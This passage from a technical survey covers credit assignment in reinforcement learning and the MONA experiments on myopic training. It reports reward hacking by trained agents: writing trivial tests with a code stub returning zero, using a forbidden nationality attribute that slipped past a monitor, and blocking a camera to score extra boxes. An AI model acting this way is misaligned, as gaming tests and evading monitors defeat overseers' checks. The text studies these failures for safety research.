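where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one result. However large $W$ grows, the batch is never worth more than $1/\rho$ independent results. If some piece of news sways a whole batch of customers so that $\rho = 0.2$, the squared error never falls below 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, and the overseer's forecast stays ahead forever. For a language model's attempts at school mathematics problems, Emadi estimates a correlation of about 0.49, which makes any number of attempts worth about two. This doesn't mean that sampling is useless. Continuations that a model samples separately from one partial solution do pin down the value of that partial solution. They reveal much less about how the same kind of step fares in other solutions.

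### Targets that mix rewards and forecasts

In a long episode, an early action's return includes the luck of every later step, and a critic can remove some of that luck. Suppose a correspondence starts with a 0.2 chance of renewal. In 40% of cases the customer replies warmly to the first email, which raises the chance to 0.5, and otherwise the customer is lost. The final result, counted as 1 for renewal and 0 otherwise, has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If an accurate critic scores the first email as soon as the customer replies, the score is 0.5 or 0, with a variance of 0.06. The remaining 0.10 came from luck later in the correspondence. However, any error in the critic's estimate becomes an error in the score.

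The one-step target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ relies on the critic as early as possible. The *n-step return* waits for $n$ rewards first:

$$G_t^{(n)} = \sum_{0 \le i < n} \gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

If the episode ends within those $n$ steps, this is simply the observed return. The *λ-return* averages over all choices of $n$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

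$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\Big[G_t^{(1)} + \lambda\, G_t^{(2)} + \lambda^2\, G_t^{(3)} + \dots\Big]$$

The $\lambda$-return, a weighted average of n-step returns, equals the one-step target at $\lambda = 0$ and the observed return at $\lambda = 1$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as the control for the trade-off between bias and variance, with lower values bringing more bias and less variance. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that averaging itself also helps, since a mixture of several n-step returns can have less variance than a single one that relies on the critic to the same degree.

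In one successful correspondence, the chance of renewal is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the first email and 0.8 after the second, and the third email secures the renewal. The renewal earns the only reward, 1, and $\gamma = 1$. With an accurate critic, the one-step target for the starting value is 0.5, the two-step target is 0.8 and the observed return is 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$ their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the $\lambda$-return is 0.7.

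To see how much credit each email gets, write the critic's surprise at each step as

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This is the *temporal-difference error*. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) estimates an action's advantage by adding up the surprises from that action onward, with later ones counting for less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

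The accurate critic's surprises in this correspondence are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. An untrained critic that assigns every state a value of 0 has a single surprise of 1, at the end.

| Credit in one successful episode | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First email, accurate critic | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Second email, accurate critic | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third email, accurate critic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
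| First email, untrained critic | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second email, untrained critic | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Third email, untrained critic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first email raised the chance of renewal by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$ it gets a credit of 0.8 in this episode, but half of the correspondences that reach a 0.5 chance of renewal end in failure, and in those it gets −0.2. The average credit is 0.3, and the variation around it is the noise of the observed return. With the untrained critic, $\lambda = 0$ gives the first email no credit until later episodes have propagated value back to it, while $\lambda = 1$ rewards it immediately, along with any useless email in the same correspondence. A two-step return would credit the second and third emails but not the first.

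An *eligibility trace* lets software assign this credit without storing the episode. In the version in *A Lyapunov Theory for Finite-Sample Guarantees of Asynchronous Q-Learning and TD-Learning Variants* (2021), a visit to a state at step $i$ has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{k-i}$ by step $k$, and each new surprise updates every state in proportion to its weight. At $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an action 63 steps before a surprise gets only about 4% of it, so the first turn of an agent's 64-turn episode depends almost entirely on the critic for its credit.

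If the critic overrates the state after an action by $e$, the action's advantage estimate is too high by $\gamma e(1-\lambda)$, because the next temporal-difference error cancels a fraction $\lambda$ of the mistake. At $\lambda = 1$ the mistake cancels completely. A mistake about the state in which the agent chose the action doesn't matter either, since it shifts the estimates for all the actions available there by the same amount. The estimator therefore gives the right average direction at $\lambda = 1$ however bad the critic is, but at $\lambda = 0$ only if the critic is accurate.

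The possible damage is large when episodes are long. For critics that are weighted sums of fixed features, the survey for economists reports that the error training settles at is no more than

$$\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the smallest error that any such critic could have. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this factor is 100 for $\lambda = 0$, about 11 for $\lambda = 0.9$, and 1 for $\lambda = 1$. It is a worst case. In the experiments behind *Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, probably because a reasonably accurate critic adds little bias. A rollout in a world model likewise swaps the luck of the real continuation for the model's errors.

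### Recovering step rewards from totals

Critics assign credit while the agent trains. A trainer might instead have a log of finished episodes, with one total reward for each, and want to know what each step contributed. Jia and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the totals are enough, given a moderate amount of extra data, so the trainer may not need to pay people to score every step.

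Their method has three stages. The trainer splits the log in half and uses the first half to fit a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

The fitted model then fills in step rewards for the second half of the log. Finally, the trainer runs any algorithm that learns from logged step rewards. With $J(\pi)$ for the true expected total under policy $\pi$ and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for the total according to the fitted model, the error satisfies

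$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of logged episodes and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models, one of which has to be the true one. The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

The most important assumption concerns the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$, which is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the logged policy did. Suppose the assistant sends ten messages, each formal or informal, and the state records only the number of the message. The logged policy chose at random, and the trainer wants to evaluate a policy that is always informal. At each step, the logged message is informal in half of the episodes on average, so $C = 2$. A sequence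 of ten informal messages appears on average in only one of every 1,024 episodes. Earlier analyses of totals depended on coverage of whole sequences, which gets exponentially worse with length, while Jia and colleagues need coverage only of single steps.

Surprisingly, this works even though errors in the step rewards could cancel in the total. A fitted model might give a friendly first email 0.3 too much reward and the second email 0.3 too little. But if the log also contains unfriendly first emails that lead to the same state, the second email's error makes their totals wrong by 0.3, which shows up as a fitting error. The errors can cancel everywhere only if every first email gets 0.3 too much, and then the model's estimate of every policy's value is unaffected. The proof makes this precise for each state that appears often enough in the log.

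The factor $H^{3/2}$ means that the data required for a given accuracy grow with $H^3$. Going from 10 steps to 64 multiplies the requirement by about 262. Learning from true step rewards also requires an amount of data proportional to $C$, so the requirements for the two kinds of data differ by at most some power of $H$. The researchers don't know whether the true difference is that large. The basic theorem requires the log to cover every policy the algorithm might choose, but a more cautious algorithm needs it to cover only the best policy. If the data are people's choices between two attempts, the error bound grows by a further factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is about 7 for $V = 1$ and about 110,000 for $V = 5$.

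Language models pose a bigger obstacle, because their actions are tokens and the state is the whole text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. If the assistant's state contained all its earlier messages, the last state would identify the complete sequence, and $C$ would be 1,024 instead of 2. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting single-step coverage is no better than coverage of whole sequences. Their theorem is therefore most useful in robotics and games, where many histories lead to the same state, although arguments about language models prompted the work.

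The log is also fixed, while many agents collect their own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely for such agents, because a wrong reward model can keep the agent in places where it learns nothing new. The paper's algorithm avoids this by fitting the reward model and the value function together. If a single fixed data distribution could cover everything the agent's possible policies might do, the algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $H^3$, within about a factor of $H$ of a standard algorithm that sees the reward at every step.

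They also prove that no such guarantee holds in general. In a family of two-step problems whose rewards depend on $d$ features, an agent that sees both step rewards needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, while one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with $d$. The sum hides a structure that each reward shows separately, so almost every attempt looks the same to the agent. Credit assignment over many steps can't be the cause, since there are only two.

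### Advantages, Q-values and shaping

A trainer who can run rollouts can instead pay each step its advantage $A^\mu(s,a)$ under some reference policy $\mu$. Jia and colleagues justify this with an identity:

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

The left side is the expected sum of $\mu$'s advantages when the agent follows $\pi$. It equals the true expected reward of $\pi$ minus a number that doesn't depend on $\pi$, so all policies have the same ranking under both rewards, even if the reference policy $\mu$ is poor.

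In the successful correspondence, the chances of renewal were 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the gains were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8. Any other sequence of chances from 0.2 to 1 gives the same sum. For example, if the chance had risen to 0.6, fallen to 0.4 and then risen to 1, the gains would have been 0.4, −0.2 and 0.6. In a failed correspondence, the chance ends at 0 instead, so the gains sum to −0.2. The assistant can therefore raise its average total only by succeeding more often.

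If the trainer instead rewards each email with its Q-value, which here is the chance of renewal after that email, the same correspondence receives 0.5 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.3. Once the chance reaches 0.8, the assistant can send a pleasantry that changes nothing and receive another 0.8. Ten pleasantries add 8, while closing the sale adds 1 and ends the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, idling forever has a discounted return of 80. When the trainer rewards the gains, a pleasantry receives 0.

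Something like this happens in practice. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions TP-GRPO, a training method for mathematical reasoning that adjusts its step rewards to reduce "repeated-step reward exploitation". The paper also warns that positive step bonuses on wrong solutions can distort training. Its own method compares each wrong solution's bonus with the average for wrong solutions to the same problem.

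Jia and colleagues use a counterexample to prove that Q-values can mislead. Every episode in it has exactly two steps, so it involves no idling. In an email version, the first email either asks about the customer's needs or offers a discount. After the question, a tailored offer earns 1 and a stock offer earns 0. After the discount, a friendly follow-up earns 2/3 and a terse one earns 1/2. The reference policy asks the question and then sends the stock offer; if it offered a discount, it would follow up tersely. The first email's Q-value under this policy is therefore 0 for the question and 1/2 for the discount.

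| Best route after each first email | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, then tailored offer | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Discount, then friendly follow-up | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained on Q-values learns to choose the discount and loses 1/3, because the follow-up is counted twice. The discount's Q-value already includes the 1/2 expected from the follow-up, and the follow-up is then rewarded in full. The same flaw lets an agent idle at 0.8 and be rewarded repeatedly for one expected sale. Using advantages avoids this by subtracting, at each step, the value that earlier rewards have already counted.

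The principle is older than language models. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the basic theorem of *potential-based reward shaping*. A trainer picks any function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode that ends at potential 0, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

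Potential-based shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. If the potential is a critic's value function, the shaped reward is the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, and if the critic is accurate, the average of $\delta_t$ is the advantage. Ngo's conversion of approval into reward has the same form, because what it subtracts at one step cancels what it adds at the next. Chen and colleagues use this cancellation in reverse. When each action has a predictable effect, they train the value function so that its step-by-step differences add up to the observed total.

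Shaping with a poor forecast therefore doesn't change which policy is best, though it may slow finding it. A learned advantage has no such guarantee unless it is the exact difference of some potential. If its root-mean-square error is $\varepsilon$ on data that cover all policies with coefficient $C$, the final policy can fall short of the best one by up to $2H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, plus any shortfall due to the training algorithm itself.

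The points above apply to training that adds up the rewards of later steps. Under myopic optimisation, the trainer can use either $Q^\mu$ or $A^\mu$ with the same result, because within any one state they differ by the same amount for every action. In the example, either would teach the assistant to offer the discount, because the first email's advantage is 1/2 for the discount and 0 for the question. The assistant would end up with 2/3, better than the reference policy's 0 but short of 1. The reference policy makes no use of the answer to the question, and only the second step's reward shows that the answer could have been useful.

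### Results in favour of step labels

Three papers from 2026 derive gaps in favour of step-level data that at first look incompatible with the theorem on totals. Emadi finds that the number of results needed to judge a step grows exponentially with the step's distance from the end. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, finds that training a verifier, a model that checks finished chains of reasoning, takes about $H/\ln H$ times as many examples without step labels. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares learning from whole reasoning chains with learning from end results only. The five analyses differ in what the step-level data contain and in what the learner has to produce:

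| Analysis | Step-level data | Learner's task | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The parts of the total reward | A good policy, from a fixed log with good coverage | A power of $H$ |
| Chen and colleagues | The parts of the total reward | A good policy, by exploring | Exponential in $d$ in the worst case |
| Emadi | Whether each step is valid | A verdict on one step | Exponential in the distance from the end |
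| Guo | Whether each step is valid | A verifier | $H/\ln H$ |
| *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* | The text of the chain | A model of how the results arise | $d$ against $d^2$ examples in one case |

Emadi asks how many final results it takes to tell whether step $t$ was sound or faulty. Let $\Delta^2$ measure how different the two cases look immediately after the step, and suppose each later step preserves at most a fraction $\eta$ of that difference. Any test with a total error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ then needs at least

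$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

results, as long as the remaining difference is small. Say the customer's mood is good or bad and flips with probability 0.05 at each exchange, which makes $\eta$ equal to 0.81. Ten further exchanges multiply the requirement by about 8, and twenty by about 68. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million results, a trainer can judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$ the limit is about 32. A check partway through shortens the distance, and if every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checks are the best arrangement.

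This bound applies only to tests that use final results alone. A critic that bootstraps also uses what happened in between. If the customer's replies reveal their mood, the trainer can learn separately how moods change and how much a good mood near the end improves the result. By the same arithmetic, a step whose effect on the results is too faint to detect changes them very little. In the example with $\eta = 0.9$, a step 110 steps from the end changes the chance of success by at most about 0.0005. Jia and colleagues ask only for a policy close to the best, so they can ignore effects of that size when the log covers the alternatives well.

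The reassurance holds only for the policy that produced the results. In the discount example, asking about the customer's needs had no effect on the reward under the reference policy, yet it was the first step of the best plan. Similarly, a model that usually ruins the second half of a proof will gain almost nothing from a correct first half, and its results won't show that the first half was worth learning. Coverage also fails here. If the logged model gets each step right 90% of the time, about 0.5% of its 50-step solutions are fully correct, and the coverage coefficient for a perfect policy is about 194. At 100 steps it is nearly 38,000. Emadi says the equivalence of totals and step rewards doesn't apply because of this exponential growth.

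Validity labels also contain information that the totals lack. In the theorem on totals, the step rewards add up to the total. In Emadi's setting, each step is labelled valid (1) or invalid (0), and a solution succeeds only if all its steps are valid, so the labels multiply. If 99% of a policy's steps are valid, the labels for a 100-step solution add up to 99 on average, but every step is valid only 37% of the time. Of 50 solutions that a language model wrote to school mathematics problems, 16% had a wrong final answer even though at least four-fifths of their steps were right. Adding up step labels can therefore train an agent toward the wrong goal, even when every label is correct.

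Guo's gap depends on a condition called *chain non-redundancy*: two models can produce the same distribution of final answers while reasoning differently, so the step that went wrong can't be identified from final answers alone. Where the condition fails, the advantage of step labels disappears. Where it holds, training without step labels is predicted to need 6.7 times as many examples for chains of 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for chains of 100. Guo notes that this factor of $H/\ln H$ is consistent with the earlier theorem because it fits within the powers of $H$ that the theorem allows. However, the ratio doesn't follow from the error bounds in Guo's own theorem, since the bounds with and without step labels differ only in a logarithm. Better support comes from a measurement on competition mathematics, where training without step labels took 4.8 times as many examples, against a prediction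 of 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mislabelled steps.

In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, the step-level data are the chains themselves, without scores. For one class of logistic models of dimension $d$ that generate chains of $d^2$ steps, learning takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples from whole chains and $d^2/\varepsilon$ from end results. For other classes, the gap can be arbitrarily large. But a reinforcement learning agent already has access to its own chain however a trainer rewards it, so this result is more relevant to the value of recording full demonstrations than to the choice between step rewards and totals.

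Training on results alone can also teach a model to evaluate steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model that writes out its thinking before predicting whether a piece of reasoning leads to the right outcome, and is rewarded only for the prediction. The paper proves that the written thinking must contain information about the individual steps if the outcome isn't obvious from the input, the predictions are accurate, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are correct. A model that can guess the outcome from a superficial feature of the input doesn't need to check the steps. A model also learns little about the steps when faulty ones often lead to success, as they do for the renewal assistant, whose clumsy email still gets a yes from 40% of customers.

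## Experiments where rewarding results taught the wrong behaviour

The mathematics of noise and credit assumes that the recorded results are accurate, but an agent can corrupt them in the experiments that Farquhar and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA, a myopic method, in three small environments where an early action can make a later reward easier to earn in a way the designer doesn't want.

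Agents received the same score at each step under both methods. Ordinary training also credited earlier actions with later rewards, while MONA credited each action only with its own score. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of passing rewards back to earlier actions, but it doesn't compare purely predicted consequences with purely actual ones. In the two environments with language models, the final action's score depended on an observed result under both methods. MONA only stopped that result from reinforcing the earlier action, which a judge had scored without seeing the result.

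### Tests that are easy to pass

In the programming environment, the agent is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. It gets a short Python problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle with given sides is isosceles, and works in two steps.

1. It writes ten tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. A frozen copy of the same model rates every test: 1 if the input is allowed and the expected output is right, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The average is the main part of the score.
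2. It writes the program. The score is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

The set-up represents work where a developer has no independent check and relies on the AI system to help define success. The rater is instructed to check whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, described the resulting loophole in a podcast interview with Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025). The agent can write tests that all use a special case, such as an empty list for which the right answer is zero, and then submit a program that always returns zero.

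The weights favour this under ordinary training. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program, so even tests the rater marked at zero would lower the reward by only 0.1. Cutting a 300-character program to 50 characters raises the reward by 0.5, and the short program passes every test.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Agents trained the ordinary way got high observed returns, but they wrote trivial tests and programs that did badly on separate tests the agents had never seen. Agents trained with MONA wrote better programs but got lower observed returns, so a developer who saw only the training reward would have picked the worse agent.

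Filan asked why MONA worked at all here, since trivial tests are correct and ought to get full marks. Lindner thought the rater probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions didn't ask for that. Even if it had scored both kinds equally, MONA would have given the model no reason to stop writing the reasonable tests it wrote at first. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. A preference for thorough tests can't explain the difference between the methods, because the same rater scored both sets of agents. But it may explain much of MONA's success, and a rater that slightly preferred trivial tests would have taught MONA's agents to write them.

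The starting point was also artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They report that without this prompt, ordinary training still taught the hack, but MONA's agents learned nothing new. The gain on the unseen tests therefore came largely from regaining ability that the prompt had suppressed. In some early versions of the environment, the model hardly ever tried the hack, and both methods produced honest agents.

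### Loans and a forbidden fact

The loan environment gives the agent each applicant's nationality, which it should not use. The researchers generated applications with details such as age, income and occupation, and labelled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses. They then reversed 30% of the labels at random and gave every applicant a nationality that matched the final label. Comparing income with expenses therefore predicts the final label 70% of the time, while nationality predicts it 100% of the time.

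The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, first writes a summary of the factors that matter. A frozen copy of the model acts as a monitor and rates from 0 to 10 how far the summary discusses or alludes to nationality, and each point costs the agent 0.1. In the second step the agent sees only its summary, not the application, and accepts or rejects the applicant. A decision that matches the label earns 1 and any other costs 1. An agent that goes by cash flow alone can average

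$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4,$$

so a much higher average is a sign that it has used nationality.

Over five seeds for each method, MONA's agents scored about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained agents scored close to the maximum of 1. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 for both. Under ordinary training, information about nationality had evidently got past the monitor and influenced the decision. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality on each application, kept everything else the same, including the label, and scored the agents again. The ordinarily trained agents' scores fell sharply, while those of MONA's agents did not change.

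The team later found evidence that the penalty had not taught the agent to conceal its reasoning. In one experiment they had accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the results were almost identical. They suspect that the agent's earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality at all. Rewarding correct decisions was enough to make the agent use the forbidden information indirectly, whether or not mentioning it openly was penalised.

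Filan raised a subtler doubt about MONA's result. A summary might accidentally carry some trace of nationality, and the second step rewards the agent for using any trace it can find, even under MONA. Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough, or the model not capable enough, for the agent to pick up such traces, and that it might learn to do so under harder optimisation. The risk is greatest when the secret is a single yes-or-no fact, as it is here, because anything more complicated is less likely to leak by accident.

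Filan also wondered why MONA's summaries were useful, since nothing rewarded the agent for including relevant facts. Lindner pointed out that the applications contain only about five to ten facts and the summaries have no length limit, so the agent can repeat nearly everything. Lindner would expect MONA to do worse with long documents and short summaries unless the overseer also scored how complete each summary was.

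### Boxes and a camera

Episodes in both language-model environments last only two steps, because longer ones were hard to train. To study longer plans, the researchers used *Camera Dropbox*, a simulated four-by-four board based on a 2015 idea of Stuart Armstrong's. The board has a hole in one corner and two boxes, and the designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for every step when none does. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, but a camera pointed at the hole ends it early when it records a box going in.

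An agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unrecorded, and then push in the first. The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and no episode lasts more than 50, so the agent increases its total reward by using this trick whenever it has time to finish.

Farquhar and colleagues computed a policy that does the intended job perfectly and based the approval on how much reward it would go on to earn from each position. This policy never tries for a second box, so blocking the camera doesn't raise the approval. An agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera. The researchers computed these agents with value iteration, an exact method that works backwards from future rewards, so the result doesn't depend on a random seed when the approval is also exact. They reported how often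 each behaviour occurred across starting positions.

They also ran three trials with neural networks trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. MONA's agents learned to push in one box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera in two of the three runs but not in the third, even though the environment was designed to bring out this hack. The paper plots the run with the highest observed reward.

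To check whether MONA succeeded only because its agents never discovered the trick of blocking the camera, the researchers started MONA training from a network that always blocked it. The network unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. This is the paper's best evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, not just what the agent happens to try.

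Other work with language models suggests that the rule for assigning credit matters even when the step scores stay the same. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites a study that attributes much of the hacking of process reward models to the usual practice of adding up future scores. Valuing a step by the lowest future score instead reduced the problem substantially. Under this rule, the ten pleasantries that added 8 to the renewal assistant's total would add nothing. Unlike MONA, however, the rule still lets later scores affect the credit for earlier actions, so an agent could gain by tampering with whichever score would otherwise be lowest.

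### How good the forecast has to be

In practice, an overseer won't have a perfect policy to consult. To simulate worse overseers, the researchers added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, in one case with a standard deviation of 0.9. A single good move toward the hole raises the exact approval by only about 0.01, so this noise obscures most of the guidance for individual moves.

When approval is noisy, an agent that looks only one step ahead can fail at the task. Letting it count its own rewards over more steps helps it find the hole without much guidance, but if it counts them over too many steps, it finds the trick with the camera. Between these limits, the agent does the task without hacking. Lindner told Filan that a range of roughly five to fifteen steps would work even with noisy approval. More noise raises the lower limit, since the agent has to make up for worse advice,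 but hardly changes the upper one, which depends on how many steps the trick takes to bring in extra reward.

Two variations support this explanation. On larger boards, the agent needed longer horizons to learn the job and to learn the trick. In another version, the board had four semi-transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without hacking. A designer can't easily use this to choose a horizon, because nobody knows in advance how many steps an unforeseen hack will take.

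Agents without approval avoided the hack better than agents with very noisy approval, but they needed a longer horizon to do the job. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that agents get their safety from the short horizon and their competence from the approval.

Random noise is also a mild kind of error, as Lindner acknowledged. It will seldom favour exactly the moves that set up a hack, and the experiments didn't test an overseer with a consistent bias. Lindner expected most biases to make an agent clumsy rather than dangerous, partly because people can correct a mistake when someone points it out. There is less reason to expect this of biases that the agent's own work reinforces.

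### Approval that depends on results

Some ways of computing approval undo MONA's protection. In the loan environment, the researchers replaced the monitor's score with the result of playing out the rest of the episode. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the summary's approval. Training was still myopic, since each summary was reinforced only by its own approval. But the agent learned to make the decision depend on nationality, so changing an applicant's nationality again changed the outcome.

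The agent could gain by influencing the model that made the decision, as the causal diagrams predict when approval depends on results. It couldn't gain by coordinating with its later self, because a different model made the decision.

This experiment is an example of the fourth of Farquhar and colleagues' six designs for approval. Each design lets the agent learn more than the one above it, at some cost in protection:

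| How the overseer arrives at approval | What the agent can learn | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help the overseer finish the job personally | Steps in plans that the overseer could carry out | Every plan beyond the overseer's own ability |
| Estimates how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Plans the overseer can judge but couldn't execute | Plans whose merit the overseer can't see |
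| Hands the estimate to a stronger forecaster | Plans that only the forecaster understands | The assurance that someone trustworthy has understood the plan |
| Finishes the episode in a simulator or in reality | Plans whose merit shows only in the result | Protection from hacks the overseer might complete unwittingly |
| Has the agent finish it in a simulator | Nearly anything ordinary training would find there | Most protection, except from hacks that need features the simulator lacks |
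| Has the agent finish it in reality and reuses the reward | Anything ordinary training would find | All of MONA's protection |

Farquhar and colleagues used the second design in their main experiments. They expect it to be right in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't produce. Their views on the third are less settled. Their post introducing the work lists prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval, but the paper warns that traders would price in a hack, such as a hidden nationality in the loan environment.

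Filan said the danger arises when an overseer correctly predicts that an action will lead to a high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high score won't approve the action for that reason, and one who sees that the score will come from cheating will disapprove. Lindner agreed, but thought this combination less likely than either of the other two cases, except where the overseer relies on something like a prediction market.

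Filan also raised the case of an agent that sets up a company or a computer program to pursue a target. An overseer can check that the target is right and predict that the company or program will hit it, but can't foresee how. Lindner replied that such an overseer is in effect approving the outcome in advance, which designers have to avoid, but admitted to having no general method for avoiding it. A rule against creating optimisers wouldn't help much, because many ordinary actions, such as asking a colleague for help, set someone else to work on a goal.

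MONA allows the overseer to consider some consequences of an action. In the discussion under Farquhar and colleagues' post, Rohin Shah recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the immediate effect of each action, such as the page that a click opens. The overseer would then catch many simple mistakes without basing approval on later results.

### Learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox was calculated exactly, which isn't possible for real tasks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this calculation with a learned approximation. One simple classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

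Heath also repackaged the public code and recalculated how often each behaviour occurred in the data that Google DeepMind had released:

| Training | Hacked | Did the job as intended | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval, Heath's pilot | 0.0% | 11.9% | About 88% |

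The top two rows confirm what the original data contain, but they don't come from new training runs. The bottom row comes from a new agent trained with a learned version of approval instead of exact approval. Short training could explain most of its failures, since it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath also changed the network and the way the program processes rewards, so the failures can't be attributed to learned approval alone.

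We can also conclude little from the absence of hacking, because blocking the camera and then delivering two boxes is harder than delivering one, and an agent that usually can't deliver one has little chance to hack. Heath makes this point too, and notes that most of the results come from a single seed. Longer training could bring back the intended behaviour, the hacking, or both.

The learned approval also depends on examples that somebody has labelled as hacks, because it uses a classifier that estimates the probability of a hack. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for cases in which the overseer can't recognise the hack, so a harder test would train the approval on intended behaviour alone.

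### Move 37 and the cost in ability

In the language-model environments, MONA's agents did better work than those from ordinary training. But these experiments don't measure how much worse MONA might do with a correct reward, because the researchers deliberately made the reward wrong in each environment. When the reward is correct, a strategy that nobody would have approved of may simply be a better one.

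The standard example of a good move that people did not understand at first is Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players initially thought it was a blunder and only later understood how good it was. The rules of Go determine who has won, so the reward is exactly right and AlphaGo could safely learn moves that no human understood. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because an overseer would not have approved it.

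Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this conceded too much. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move rather than dismissing it, and commentators came to see some of its point after it was played. A top player might have given it a high score. Filan suggested that some openings that Go programs discovered are better examples, because people see their merit only after following the play for perhaps ten moves. Since a game lasts about 200 moves, an overseer who looked a little way ahead could still approve of many of these openings.

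Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using the judgement of a program as strong as a good amateur for approval, and measuring how far the new program surpasses its judge. Lindner liked the idea and expected MONA to play well above human level but miss some exceptional moves. The proof that MONA can outperform the policy behind its approval doesn't establish by how much, so only an experiment like this could show it.

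Lindner's optimism about other work comes from supervising research, where it is much easier to recognise a student's good proposal than to come up with it. If that holds for AI systems, overseers could train agents that are better researchers than they are. But approval from experts is expensive, which probably outweighs any computation saved by not passing rewards back through an episode.

### Hacks within a single step

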